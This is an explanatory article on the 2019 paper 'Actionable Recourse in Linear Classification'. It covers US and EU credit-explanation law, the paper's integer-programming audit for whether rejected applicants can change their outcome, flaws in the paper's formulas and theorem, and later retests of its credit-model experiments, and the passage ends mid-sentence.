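# "Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019)

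## What does it mean to have recourse against a model?

Many lenders use a statistical model to decide who gets a loan. In machine learning, a rejected applicant has *recourse* if they can get the decision they want from the same model by changing inputs within their control, such as their savings or debts. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, by Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu, sets out this idea and a method for checking whether a model gives recourse to each person it rejects. Spangher and Ustun (2018) presented a short version under the same title at a workshop on fairness in machine learning in Stockholm. The full paper appeared in January 2019 at FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and the authors posted an extended version that November.

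The method applies to linear classifiers, which include traditional credit scorecards. A linear classifier multiplies each *feature* (an input such as income) by a weight, adds the results and accepts the person if the total reaches a threshold. In symbols, it accepts when w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d ≥ 0, where x₁ to x_d are the features, w₁ to w_d are their weights, and w₀ is the threshold with its sign reversed.

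Suppose a lender accepts anyone with at least 60 points, and a woman who earns $45,000 and has had credit for two years applies. The numbers are invented. The last column gives the average points of applicants who barely pass.

| Feature | Weight | Her value | Her points | Average of those who just pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | 1 per $1,000 | $45,000 | 45 | 42 |
| Length of credit history | 3 per year | 2 years | 6 | 21 |
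| Missed payments in the past year | −10 each | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Past bankruptcy | −40 | none | 0 | −2 |
| Total | | | 51 | 60 |

She is nine points short, and the model rejects her.

### What the lender must tell her

In the United States, the lender must send her an *adverse action notice*. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires this, and a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), implements the act through Regulation B. Under that rule (CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*), the lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify her. The notice must either give specific reasons for the decision or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them.

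In their introduction, Ustun and colleagues mistakenly attribute the duty to explain the principal reason to the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The duty comes from ECOA, which they name correctly later in the paper. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and, generally, up to four key factors that lowered it. Disclosing those factors does not satisfy ECOA, according to the official commentary on Regulation B, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*.

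The "principal reasons" a lender gives under ECOA must be specific, so it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB does not set a number of reasons, though it thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender must name factors that it actually scored, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

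A reason of this kind may not show the applicant how to get approved, because of how lenders are allowed to choose reasons. One method the CFPB accepts is to compare the applicant's points on each feature with the average for people who only just passed, and to report the features on which the applicant fell furthest below. In the example, the woman is 15 points below that average on length of credit history and above it on everything else, so her notice would give length of credit history as the reason. This fairly explains why her score was low, but it is poor advice. She cannot speed up her credit history, and the notice would not state that three more years would be enough. It would also leave out income, on which she already beats the average, although a $9,000 raise would get her the loan. If she also had a past bankruptcy, the notice would list that first, even though it is the one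 feature she can do nothing about.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB traced the notice requirement to two goals, preventing discrimination and educating consumers. It explained that people who know the reasons for a decision can try to improve their credit status or correct a lender's mistake. Something like recourse is thus among the law's aims, but lenders don't have to include it in the notice. Ustun and colleagues propose adding a flipset, a list of changes that would each be enough to reverse the decision.

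The 2022 circular mainly concerned models so complex that the lender itself cannot tell why they rejected someone. The CFPB said that the duty is the same whatever technology a lender uses, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (CFPB, 2023) addressed lenders that tick the closest item on the agency's sample form, a checklist of reasons such as too few credit references. The CFPB wrote that if a model rejected someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

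The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* reports that the agency did not question the content of any of them and left open reinstating some. The circulars only interpreted the rule, so the duty to give specific and accurate reasons remains in force. A later amendment, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, concerns other parts of the regulation. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes in force since July 21, 2026: an end to liability for disparate impact, a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and new limits on special-purpose credit programs.

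Some states are going further than federal law. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct errors. In the European Union, the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) that people whose credit is scored by an automated system can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The court indicated that showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides for a further right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision.

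### What research offered before the paper

Computer scientists had already studied how to change a prediction model's inputs to obtain a desired result. Charu Aggarwal, Chen Chen and Jiawei Han named this problem *inverse classification* in 2010. Other researchers used the idea to reverse-engineer quality rankings and to look for ways to lower a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Spangher and Ustun presented recourse as a new application of inverse classification.

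The closer precursor is the *counterfactual explanation*, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the inputs that would have led the model to a different decision, for example that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of $54,000. It is more useful to a rejected applicant than a list of principal reasons because it gives a specific figure and the decision that would have resulted.

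Ustun and colleagues call this work seminal but make two objections to using it for an audit. First, the method does not restrict changes to those a person can make. It could return the explanation that an applicant with a past bankruptcy would have got the loan without it, which may be true of the model but is no use to the applicant. Second, failing to find a usable change does not prove that none exists. They say the 2017 method considers only changes that appear in the training data as the difference between two people, so it can miss others. This objection does not really depend on their description of the method, because any search that covers only some of the possible changes can miss a usable one. An auditor who wants to assert that a lender's model shuts someone out therefore needs proof that no usable change exists.

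### The definition

A person rejected by a lender's model has recourse if they can change the decision by changing their own features. Unlike in an appeal, nobody reviews the original decision, and the model stays the same. Ustun and colleagues write f(x) = −1 when the model rejects a person with features x, and f(x) = +1 when it accepts them. An *action* a is a list of changes to the features, and the *action set* A(x) contains every action the person is assumed to be able to take. The person has recourse if A(x) contains at least one action for which f(x + a) = +1. If it contains none, the rejection is a *fixed prediction*, and the person will keep being rejected as long as the lender uses the model.

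Whether a person has recourse then depends on which changes the action set allows. A person can change an *actionable* feature, such as income or the number of credit cards, but only to values that make sense. Someone with five cards can go down to three but not to half a card. An *immutable* feature, such as sex, allows no change. A *conditionally immutable* feature, such as whether someone has a doctorate, allows change only from some starting values, since a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one.

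Deciding which features are actionable involves judgment as well as fact. People can change their marital status, but Ustun and colleagues say it should not count as actionable, presumably because no one should have to marry to get a loan. Two auditors who disagree about such cases can reach different conclusions about the same model.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu argue that models should provide recourse wherever equal opportunity laws apply, as in lending and hiring, and wherever people ought to have some control over the decision, as with social services. They extend the argument to criminal justice, where a model might use age and criminal history to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They argue that a defendant with a cleared record should be able to get a favorable prediction, because otherwise the model would give some people an unfavorable one for their age alone.

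### How ordinary practice takes recourse away

A model can leave people without recourse even if no one intends it to. The most obvious cause is the choice of features. When a model gives weight to an immutable feature, one that applicants cannot change, some applicants must compensate by changing other features, and they may not be able to change those enough. Lenders still have good reasons to use immutable features, because they can make predictions more accurate and applicants cannot manipulate them.

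A stricter threshold can also remove recourse, even if the features stay the same. For example, a simpler score might give one point each for having a savings account, having a retirement account and having missed no payment this year, and subtract two points for a past bankruptcy. With a threshold of one point, an applicant with a bankruptcy can still qualify by meeting all three conditions, since 3 − 2 = 1. If the threshold rises to two, no applicant with a bankruptcy can ever qualify, although everyone else still can. Ustun and colleagues give the example of a lender that raises the predicted probability it requires from 50% to 80%.

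Recourse can also disappear when a model's *target population*, the people a lender will use it on, differs from the people whose data trained it. A feature that offered a way to approval in the training data may be missing, unchangeable or unfavorably distributed in the target population. For example, if a score rewards punctual mortgage payments, homeowners with mortgages can improve their scores by paying on time, but tenants can't improve theirs this way. The developer, who sees only the training data, may have no sign of the problem.

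Finally, a person may have recourse but be unable to use it in practice. If the woman in the first example had a past bankruptcy, her total would be 11 points, and with nothing else changed she would need an income of $94,000, more than double what she earns. Her rejection would not be a fixed prediction, but that would make little difference to her. Ustun and colleagues therefore want an audit to check whether a person has recourse and to measure how hard the required change would be.

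### When a linear classifier guarantees recourse

The paper contains three short results, which the authors call remarks, on when a linear classifier leaves everyone a way to be accepted. The first is that everyone has recourse if all the features are actionable and the model does not give everyone the same prediction. This is because a rejected person can change their features to match those of anyone the model accepts. The authors suggest that regulators could use this result to screen models by asking whether a person can change all of the inputs. However, the proof works only if "actionable" means that a person can change every feature to any value and in any combination, which rules out features that can only increase, such as level of education.

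The second remark covers unbounded features. If a person can raise or lower one feature with a nonzero weight without limit, they have recourse whatever their other features are, because a large enough change in that feature will outweigh the rest. (An early version of the paper states this remark for bounded features, which must be a mistake, since the proof relies on a feature that can move arbitrarily far.) Income is such a feature in the first example, which is why even a bankruptcy does not fix the prediction.

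The third remark is that when features have limits, as real ones do, a single immutable feature can be enough to deny some people recourse. The proof uses a score much like the one with the savings account. There are d yes-or-no features worth one point each, the threshold is d, and one immutable feature subtracts more than a point. Anyone with the immutable feature ends up below d − 1 points even after earning all d of the others.

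Most real models mix actionable and immutable features, so whether an audit finds recourse often depends on the limits the auditor sets. If the auditor caps income too low, the audit will wrongly find that some people cannot change their predictions. If the cap is very high, almost everyone will have recourse, but some will need a salary they could not realistically earn. Ustun and colleagues prefer to err towards generous limits and use the measure of difficulty to identify the unrealistic cases.

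The third remark also shows that transparency does not guarantee recourse. People who worry that a model may leave them with no way to change its decision often ask for the model to be open or explainable. The savings-account score is fully open, with four features and whole-number weights that anyone can add up in their head. Yet with the threshold at two, an applicant with a bankruptcy who reads all of it will learn only that nothing they can do will get them approved. Better prediction does not guarantee recourse either. Ustun and colleagues construct a case in which a good outcome is likely only for people who have all of several yes-or-no features, one of them immutable. The most accurate classifier possible then rejects everyone who lacks the immutable feature, whatever else they do.

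Spangher and Ustun doubted that regulators could effectively police individual choices such as the threshold or the set of features. They proposed instead examining the finished model, person by person, on the population it will be used on.

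## How does the audit find out whether a person can change the decision?

An auditor takes the rejected people one at a time and looks for the easiest allowed change that would get each of them accepted. Ustun and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a in A(x).

As before, A(x) is the person's action set and +1 means acceptance. The auditor chooses how to measure the cost of a change, as long as making no change has zero cost and a larger change never has a lower cost than a smaller one.

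If the optimization problem has a solution, that solution is the easiest change in the action set that would reverse the rejection. If it has no solution, the rejection is fixed, meaning that no change in the set would reverse it. Both results are proven only for the action set the auditor specified.

A small invented scorecard gives one case of each:

score = 1.5 + 2 × savings account − 1 × credit cards − 4 × ever defaulted.

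The lender approves anyone who scores 0 or more. Applicant A has no savings account, three credit cards and no default, and so scores −1.5. Applicant B is the same except for a past default, and scores −5.5. Both can open a savings account and close cards, but B cannot undo the default. The table gives the score for every combination of features they can reach.

| Cards kept | A, no account | A, with account | B, no account | B, with account |
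|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −5.5 | −3.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −4.5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

A can get approved by opening an account or by closing two cards. B reaches −0.5 at best, so B has no recourse.

### Describing what a person can change

Before solving anything, the auditor has to specify the action set. Ustun, Spangher and Liu released a Python library for this, *actionable-recourse*, and its page on PyPI, the Python package repository, shows how it works. For each feature, the auditor can rule out any change, allow change in only one direction, set minimum and maximum values, and choose the step size between them. The library supplies default ranges and steps, but the auditor has to mark immutable features by hand.

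It is easy to misstate which features a person can change. The sample code on the page marks being married and the age bands as immutable and lets education only increase. But it lets total months overdue vary from 0 to 100, while the paper's audit treats that feature as immutable. An auditor who copied the sample could find recourse for people who, on the paper's assumptions, have none.

### The integer program, line by line

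Listing every combination works for two features but not for a realistic model. In one of the credit data sets that Ustun and colleagues use, eight features are actionable, and four of these are dollar amounts with between 1,418 and 3,420 allowed values each. The eight features together allow almost 50 quadrillion combinations. Ustun and colleagues therefore turn the problem into an *integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Software for such problems splits the combinations into groups and discards a whole group if even the best action it could contain would fail or be too difficult. It can then find the easiest action, or prove that there is none, without trying every combination.

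The program starts from a grid of allowed changes. For each actionable feature j, the auditor lists the possible changes a_j1, a_j2 and so on. For A, the list for the savings account has one entry (+1) and the list for credit cards has three (−1, −2 and −3). Immutable features have no list.

Each entry has an on/off variable v_jk, which equals 1 if the person makes that change and 0 if not. Each feature also has a variable u_j, which equals 1 if the person leaves the feature alone. Two constraints tie these together:

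u_j + Σ_k v_jk = 1

a_j = Σ_k a_jk v_jk

The upper line requires exactly one choice per feature, either leaving it alone or making one of the listed changes. The lower line converts that choice into the amount by which the feature changes. If A closes two cards, the variable for −2 is on, the other card variables are off, and the change in cards is −2.

Next comes the requirement that the action reverse the decision:

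Σ_j w_j a_j ≥ −(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d)

The left side is the points the person gains, and the right side is how far they fall short. A has to gain at least 1.5 points. B has to gain 5.5 but can gain at most 5, with 2 from the account and 3 from the cards. The minus sign is missing from this constraint in the paper, as it was in Spangher and Ustun's workshop version. This must be a mistake, because without the sign A would need to gain only −1.5 points and could get approved by doing nothing. The sign is correct in an alternative program in the paper's appendix.

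The last line adds up the cost:

cost = Σ_j Σ_k c_jk v_jk

Here c_jk is the cost of each listed change, which the auditor computes before running the solver. Because the solver receives these costs as fixed numbers, the cost function can have almost any shape.

An auditor can add more constraints using the same variables. For example, Σ_j (1 − u_j) ≤ 2 lets the person change at most two features. The auditor also has to add any constraints that link features, or the solver may return a set of changes nobody can make. For instance, a person's age has to increase as their account history gets longer.

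Ustun and colleagues report that CPLEX, a commercial solver from IBM, takes at most 0.1 seconds to solve each program. At that speed, an audit of 10,000 rejected applicants would take less than 17 minutes. An auditor can avoid needing a commercial licence by using the open-source solver CBC, as Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) did in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*.

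The audit proves whether each person it checks can change the decision, but its result for the target population is an estimate, because the auditor usually has only a sample. Finding recourse for everyone in the sample does not guarantee that the next applicant will have it. Spangher and Ustun left guarantees of that kind to future work.

### Why a grid does not hide recourse

Cards come in whole numbers, but income can take almost any value, and a grid includes only some of them. Ustun and colleagues prove that the gaps between grid points cannot make the audit report a fixed prediction for a person who has recourse, as long as the grid includes the lowest and highest allowed value of each feature.

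The proof uses the lack of interaction between features in a linear score, so a person gets the highest possible score by moving every feature with a positive weight as far up as allowed and every feature with a negative weight as far down as allowed. The grid includes all of these end points, and if the score is too low there, it is also too low everywhere in between.

When features move independently, an auditor can therefore detect a fixed prediction by addition. B, for example, can gain at most 2 + 3 = 5 points but is 5.5 short. The integer program is still necessary for finding the easiest change and for cases where features do not move independently. The proof does not apply to those cases because a joint constraint may put the best reachable combination between grid points.

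A coarse grid can also overstate the cost. The woman earning $45,000 in the earlier example needed a raise of $9,000, but with income in steps of $5,000, the smallest sufficient raise on the grid would be $10,000. Ustun and colleagues show that the error is at most c_x √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), where δ_j is the largest gap in the grid for feature j and c_x is the cost per unit of distance, so finer steps shrink the error.

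However, this guarantee covers costs proportional to the distance a person moves, while Ustun, Spangher and Liu recommend costs based on percentiles. A $5,000 step may cross many percentiles in the middle of the income distribution but hardly any at the top. The library can space the grid by percentiles instead of dollars, which solves much of the problem.

The appendix also gives a program that handles real-valued features without a grid. The authors prefer the grid because the alternative requires linear costs, which would exclude both of their cost functions.

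### Putting a number on difficulty

Closing two credit cards and opening a savings account have no common unit, so Ustun and colleagues compare them by how far each would move a person relative to everyone else. They write Q_j(z) for the share of the target population whose value of feature j is at most z. Suppose 20% of people have at most one credit card, 60% have at most three, and 55% have no savings account.

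For audits, the authors propose the *maximum percentile shift*:

cost = max_j |Q_j(x_j + a_j) − Q_j(x_j)|

Closing two cards moves A from the 60th percentile to the 20th, at a cost of 0.40. Opening an account moves A from the 55th to the 100th, at a cost of 0.45. A's cost of recourse is the smaller of the two, 0.40, so A has to move at least one feature by at least 40 percentiles to get approved.

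With this interpretation, auditors can run a single audit with generous limits and count how many people have a cost above 0.5 or 0.9, instead of running separate audits that allow shifts of up to 50 and 90 percentiles.

The measure has weaknesses too. It records only the largest shift, so a person who must move five features by 40 percentiles each gets the same value as A. It also treats a percentile as equally hard to gain on every feature, although Ustun, Spangher and Liu suggest that an expert could set different weights.

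The cost measure also gives odd results for yes-or-no features. The cost of acquiring one equals the share of people who already have it. If 90% of people had a savings account, opening one would cost 0.90, and if only 10% had one, it would cost 0.10. One would expect a common feature to cost less, since something that almost everyone has is usually easy to get.

Auditors also have to read the costs together with the share of people who have recourse. In a sample of A and B, half have recourse and the median cost is 0.40, because B has no cost to include. The median cost could therefore fall if the people with the highest costs lost recourse entirely.

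For flipsets, the authors propose a different function, the *total log-percentile shift*:

cost = Σ_j log[(1 − Q_j(x_j + a_j)) / (1 − Q_j(x_j))]

The quantity 1 − Q_j is the share of people above a given value. The cost function is meant to treat a step as harder the closer a person already is to the top. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile reduces the share above from 50% to 45%, which gives a cost of size 0.105. Moving from the 90th to the 95th halves the share above, from 10% to 5%, which gives a cost of size 0.693, more than six times as large.

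The printed formula gives both of these a negative sign, so a solver minimising it would select the hardest upward moves, the opposite of what the authors intend. Inverting the fraction would not fix this, because A closes cards and so moves *down* the distribution, where the sign is now positive and would become negative. Absolute values work in both directions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (2022) uses them and adds a matching term for the share of people below, so that moves near the bottom also get a high difficulty score.

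Yes-or-no features cause trouble here as well. Opening an account puts A at the 100th percentile, where the share above is zero and the cost is infinite, so an auditor has to cap the percentile. With a cap at the 99th, opening the account costs 3.81 and closing two cards costs 0.69. This gap is far wider than the one between 0.45 and 0.40 under the other measure, and its size depends on an arbitrary cap.

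Both functions also count each change separately, even if one causes another. *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020) adds a cost that depends on the order of the changes. In its synthetic loan data, one more unit of job skill raises income by six units. The log-percentile cost alone recommends raising income by five. With the order included, the method recommends raising job skill by one and then income by six. The higher skill should produce the whole increase in income, so the second recommendation need not take more work. The 2020 method also covers tree ensembles and neural networks, which the 2019 method does not.

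### Building A's flipset

A single recommendation may be impossible for reasons only the applicant knows. A might need all three cards, for instance. The authors therefore solve the program repeatedly, each time ruling out the combination of features that the previous solution used. If S is the set of features it changed and n is the number of actionable features, the added constraint is:

Σ_{j in S} (1 − u_j) + Σ_{j not in S} u_j ≤ n − 1

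Each feature that matches the earlier pattern adds one to the left side. A full repeat would total n, so at least one feature has to differ.

For A, using the log-percentile cost with absolute values and the cap, the procedure runs as follows:

| Round | Cheapest remaining action | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close two cards | 0.5 |
| 2 | Open a savings account | 0.5 |
| 3 | Open a savings account and close one card | 1.5 |
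| 4 | None, so the procedure stops | |

The result in round 4 proves that no other combination of features would work. The action in round 3 is no use to A because opening the account is enough by itself. It still appears because the constraint rules out only the exact combinations already used, not larger ones that contain them.

Changing more features at once can be useful when it makes the individual changes smaller. In one of the paper's flipsets, a person could get approved by raising their most recent payment from $0 to $790, or by raising it to $515 and having one more month with a zero balance. The solver produced all five items in that flipset in at most a second.

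An auditor who wants items with no features in common can instead set u_j = 1 for every feature already used. (The paper prints u_j = 0, which by its own definition would force the person to change those features again.)

The example also shows why a flipset needs a cost that sums over all the changes in an action. Under the maximum percentile shift, opening an account has a cost of 0.45 whether or not A also closes a card. The two actions would tie in round 2, and the solver might return the one that closes a card unnecessarily.

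A flipset guarantees approval only if the model and the other features stay the same. If A opens a savings account and then takes out a fourth card, the score falls back to −0.5. For B, round 1 finds nothing, so the flipset is empty. Ustun and colleagues point out that a lender who produced a flipset for every rejected applicant would therefore discover a fixed prediction the first time one occurred.

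### The bound on average cost

The paper also contains a theorem that is supposed to limit the average cost of recourse among the people a model rejects. It assumes that cost is proportional to the distance a person moves:

average cost ≤ [π c₊ − (1 − π) c₋ + 2 c_max R] / ‖w_A‖²

Here π is the share of rejected people who would have repaid, and ‖w_A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared actionable weights. The other terms describe the actionable features' contribution to the score, scaled by each person's cost per unit of distance. This scaled contribution averages c₊ among rejected people who would have repaid and c₋ among those who would not, and its largest absolute value is c_max. R is the share of rejected people for whom the contribution has the wrong sign, meaning negative for someone who would have repaid or positive for someone who would not.

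The theorem is false as printed. Its proof relies on a lemma about the distance from a person to the model's decision boundary, which Ustun, Spangher and Liu credit to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). In the original result, this distance is the absolute value of the full score divided by the length of the weight vector. When only some features can change, the divisor becomes ‖w_A‖, the length of the vector of those features' weights, but the score must still include the intercept and the immutable features. The printed lemma omits these from the score and divides by the squared length.

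A single example shows the error. Suppose a model has one actionable feature, with weight 2, and everyone it rejects has the value 0 on that feature and a fixed part of the score equal to −4. Each must raise the feature by 2, and the correct formula gives |−4| / 2 = 2. The printed lemma uses the actionable part of the score, which is 2 × 0 = 0, so it gives a distance of 0. Every term of the bound is then 0, although the true average cost is 2.

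The squared length is a separate mistake. Multiplying every weight and the intercept by ten leaves all decisions unchanged, so it should not change how far anyone has to move, but under the printed lemma the distance falls to a tenth of what it was.

Even the corrected distance would be a poor guide to recourse, because it ignores the action set. For A it is 1.5 / √5, or about 0.67, which corresponds to opening part of an account and closing part of a card. For B it is about 2.46, an ordinary value, even though B has no recourse.

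Ustun and colleagues use the theorem to warn that a lender could reduce the bound by rejecting more people who would have repaid and who could easily change the decision. The warning is reasonable even without the theorem, since adding easy cases to any group lowers its average difficulty.

The extended version of November 2019 still contains the error, and there appears to be no published erratum. Pawelczyk and colleagues later generalised the bound to people who must satisfy two models at once. They wrote that their result reduces to the 2019 theorem when both models are the same linear model, but their version uses the full score, so it does not reduce to the formula as printed. The error does not affect the audit, which solves the integer program for each person and never uses the bound.

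## What did the audits of credit models find, and do the findings hold?

Ustun, Spangher and Liu ran their audit on three public credit data sets to show that a developer's ordinary choices can change who has recourse and how hard it is to use. They did not try to estimate how many real lenders have this problem.

### Tuning a credit card model

One data set covers 30,000 credit card holders, and the model predicts whether each will default on a future payment. The paper's text gives the number of features as 16, but its feature table lists 17. In the audit, people could change their spending and payments and raise their level of education, but they could not change their age, marital status or past late payments.

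Ustun and colleagues trained nine versions of a logistic regression model, a linear classifier that also produces a probability. The versions differed only in the strength of an ℓ1 penalty, which keeps a model simple by pushing its weights towards zero. Developers routinely try several strengths and keep the one with the lowest error on data held back from training.

The error was nearly the same across the nine versions, but recourse varied considerably. Every rejected person had recourse under weak penalties, but some had none under strong penalties, which shrank the weights on actionable features more than the weights on immutable ones. Among those who still had recourse, the largest shift needed in any one feature rose from a median of 20 percentiles to 39. A developer who picked the most accurate version would have left some people without recourse, although a slightly weaker penalty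 gave similar accuracy and left everyone a way to be accepted.

An auditor can see which features cause the fixed predictions by running the audit with a feature locked and then unlocked. Here the cause was a yes-or-no feature for whether a person had ever defaulted. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with one for whether the person has *recently* defaulted, which can change as time passes. They write that this would give everyone recourse, but they report no results from a retrained model. Two other immutable features, the number of late payments and the total months overdue, carry similar information. A retrained model might shift some of the weight to them, so a lender would need to repeat the audit after the change.

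One example is enough to establish the main finding, and this audit provides one. However, "Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" audited the models on the same people used to train them, so the figures may not carry over to new applicants.

### A model trained without young adults

Young adults have short credit histories, so they get fewer loans and rarely appear in the data that lenders use to train the next model. Ustun and colleagues simulated this with *Give Me Some Credit*, a data set from the competition site Kaggle that covers 150,000 people. Its ten features describe a person's age, dependents and recent finances, and the model uses them to predict financial distress within two years.

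Ustun, Spangher and Liu trained a baseline model on everyone and a second model on data without people under 35, then audited both on the whole population. Each model approved 10% of people, and the action set and cost function stayed the same, so any difference in the cost of recourse had to come from the training data. The median cost for people under 35 was 0.66 under the second model and 0.14 under the baseline. Costs for older people differed much less between the two models. An early version of the paper used a milder design, which kept a tenth of the under-35s in the second model's training data and approved half of all applicants. It found a similar gap, 0.79 against 0.11.

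The published weights suggest why. A year of age adds 0.049 to the score in the model trained on the skewed data, compared with 0.038 in the baseline, and young people can't change their age. Opening another credit line adds 0.005, less than half the 0.011 it adds in the baseline.

The action set is much less convincing. It treats eight of the ten features as changeable, including three counts of late payments, even though the credit card audit treated payment history as immutable. A borrower can wait for an old late payment to matter less but cannot undo it, so the audit may find recourse for people who have none.

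The weights on these counts are also strange:

| Number of payments late by | Baseline model | Model trained on skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| 30–59 days | −0.508 | −0.342 |
| 60–89 days | +0.852 | +0.337 |
| 90 days or more | −0.374 | −0.220 |

Both models give people *more* points for paying 60 to 89 days late. In the baseline model, one such late payment raises the score about as much as an extra $23,700 of monthly income. This is probably because the three counts of late payments tend to rise together, so the fitting procedure can give one of them a misleading sign as long as the others offset it.

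The solver used this weight, as it should have given the action set. The paper's flipsets include advice that no lender could send a customer, such as going from no payments 60 to 89 days late to one. The early version's example is a 32-year-old who earns $3,416 a month. To satisfy the baseline model, this person should pay 60 to 89 days late twice, go from one credit line to five, raise their income to $5,980 and take on more debt. To satisfy the other model, they should make the same two late payments, have 12 credit lines and raise their income to $23,000, the highest the audit allowed.

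This also affects the headline numbers. Few borrowers have a payment 60 to 89 days late, so acquiring one moves a person only a few percentiles, and the audit counts it as easy. The model trained on skewed data rewards it less than half as much. Some of the gap between 0.14 and 0.66 may therefore reflect how much each model rewards late payment. The experiment shows that training data can change the cost of recourse, but its figures are a poor guide to how much harder it would be for young adults to get a real loan.

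### Men and women in the German data

The smallest data set describes 1,000 loan customers in Germany. Ustun and colleagues left gender out of the model and approved anyone with at least an 80% predicted chance of repaying. They then compared rejected men and women who had the same actual outcome and similar predicted risk. The cost of recourse still differed between the sexes, but they don't state the size of the gap in the text. Each comparison must also include few people, because the customers are divided by gender, outcome and risk.

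This kind of gap is possible because two people with the same score can have different ways to improve it. For example, the model adds 0.389 points for being single, and the audit treats that feature as immutable. If men and women get their points from different features, they will also differ in which points they can still gain.

The German model has odd weights too. It adds 0.219 points for missed payments, which the audit treats as changeable. It also subtracts 0.324 for a checking balance of at least 0 and adds 0.254 for one of at least 200, so the highest-scoring combination is an impossible balance that is both below 0 and at least 200. A constraint linking the two features would rule this out.

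### Retesting the tool with joint constraints

*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a tool does not enforce *joint constraints*, which tie several features together. Ustun co-wrote the paper, so it partly corrects his own earlier work.

Before running the model, their method builds a *reachable set*, which contains every combination of features the person could get to, including their current one. A solver finds the smallest allowed change, and the method adds the resulting combination to the set, rules that change out and repeats until none is left. The auditor then runs the model on every combination in the set. If the model rejects them all, the person cannot change the prediction. To keep the sets manageable, the method splits the features into groups that people can change independently of one another and handles each group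 separately.

A small example in the paper shows how an accurate model can make predictions that people cannot change. The model uses two features, whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both can change only from no to yes, so someone with a yes for both cannot change either. Of the 42 people in that position, 27 fail to repay and 15 repay, so the most accurate classifier rejects all 42. None of them can change the decision, including the 15 who would have repaid.

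Kothari and colleagues used the German data, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC, a data set from the scoring company FICO on home equity lines of credit. They converted continuous features into yes-or-no bands and treated late-payment history as immutable. They ran the 2019 tool with limits only on single features and compared its answers with the reachable sets. A *loophole* is a recommendation that is impossible because it breaks a constraint the tool did not enforce. The table gives percentages of the people a logistic regression rejected.

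| | HELOC | Give Me Some Credit | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no recourse | 22.2% | 15.6% | 7.4% |
| 2019 tool finds no action | 14.1% | 15.6% | 8.3% |
| 2019 tool recommends something impossible | 41.1% | 40.7% | 2.2% |

The tool was much better at counting people without recourse than at recommending changes to the rest. On Give Me Some Credit, its count was exact, but almost half of its recommendations were impossible. On the German data, its count was close and few recommendations failed.

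The tool did worse on both measures on the HELOC data. Everyone it reported as having no way to be accepted did have none, but it missed another 8.1% of rejected people in the same position and recommended changes they could not make. A further 33.0% did have a way to be accepted, but the tool recommended an impossible one instead.

On the German data, the tool also made a small error in the other direction, finding no action for 1.3% of people who did have one. An exact method that leaves out constraints would normally only make recourse look easier, but some joint constraints probably make new actions possible as well as ruling others out. In this data set, staying longer at an address also makes a person older, and the 2019 tool held age fixed, so it could not count any points that came with age.

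### How serious are the loopholes?

Some loopholes would have an applicant attempt something impossible, while others are closer to bookkeeping errors. For the Give Me Some Credit dataset, every joint constraint that Kothari and colleagues list concerns features split into bands. Monthly income, for example, becomes three features: at least $3,000, at least $5,000 and at least $10,000. A tool that treats these as unrelated may recommend an income that is at least $10,000 but not at least $5,000. A sensible reader would take this to mean $10,000. But earning that much would not guarantee approval, because it also turns on the $5,000 feature, which changes the score.

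The 2019 experiment on the same data used income as a single number, so this contradiction could not have arisen there. The 40.7% therefore measures the result of using the tool on banded data without linking the bands. It is not an error rate for the flipsets in the original paper, but the warning matters in practice because banding is common in credit scoring.

HELOC has more substantive constraints. For instance, as the time since a person's last missed payment grows, their account history must grow too. Kothari and colleagues also used HELOC to show how missing constraints create an illusion of recourse. When they enforced only immutability and sensible values for each feature, the 2019 tool found an action for 99.9% of rejected people, but 95.5% of rejected people got an impossible one. Adding rules about which features can only rise or only fall cut these figures to 85.9% and 41.1%.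 With every constraint enforced, 77.8% had recourse.

Other tools are not necessarily better. DiCE, a popular program for generating counterfactual explanations of any kind of model, gave impossible advice to 34.4% of the people rejected by the HELOC logistic regression. It also found no recourse for 21.0% who did have it, a mistake the 2019 tool never made on that data set.

The rates of fixed predictions in the retest depend on assumptions as well. Kothari and colleagues say that they used only indisputable constraints, in which case real applicants, who face further limits, would have even less recourse. Yet some of their constraints are open to dispute:

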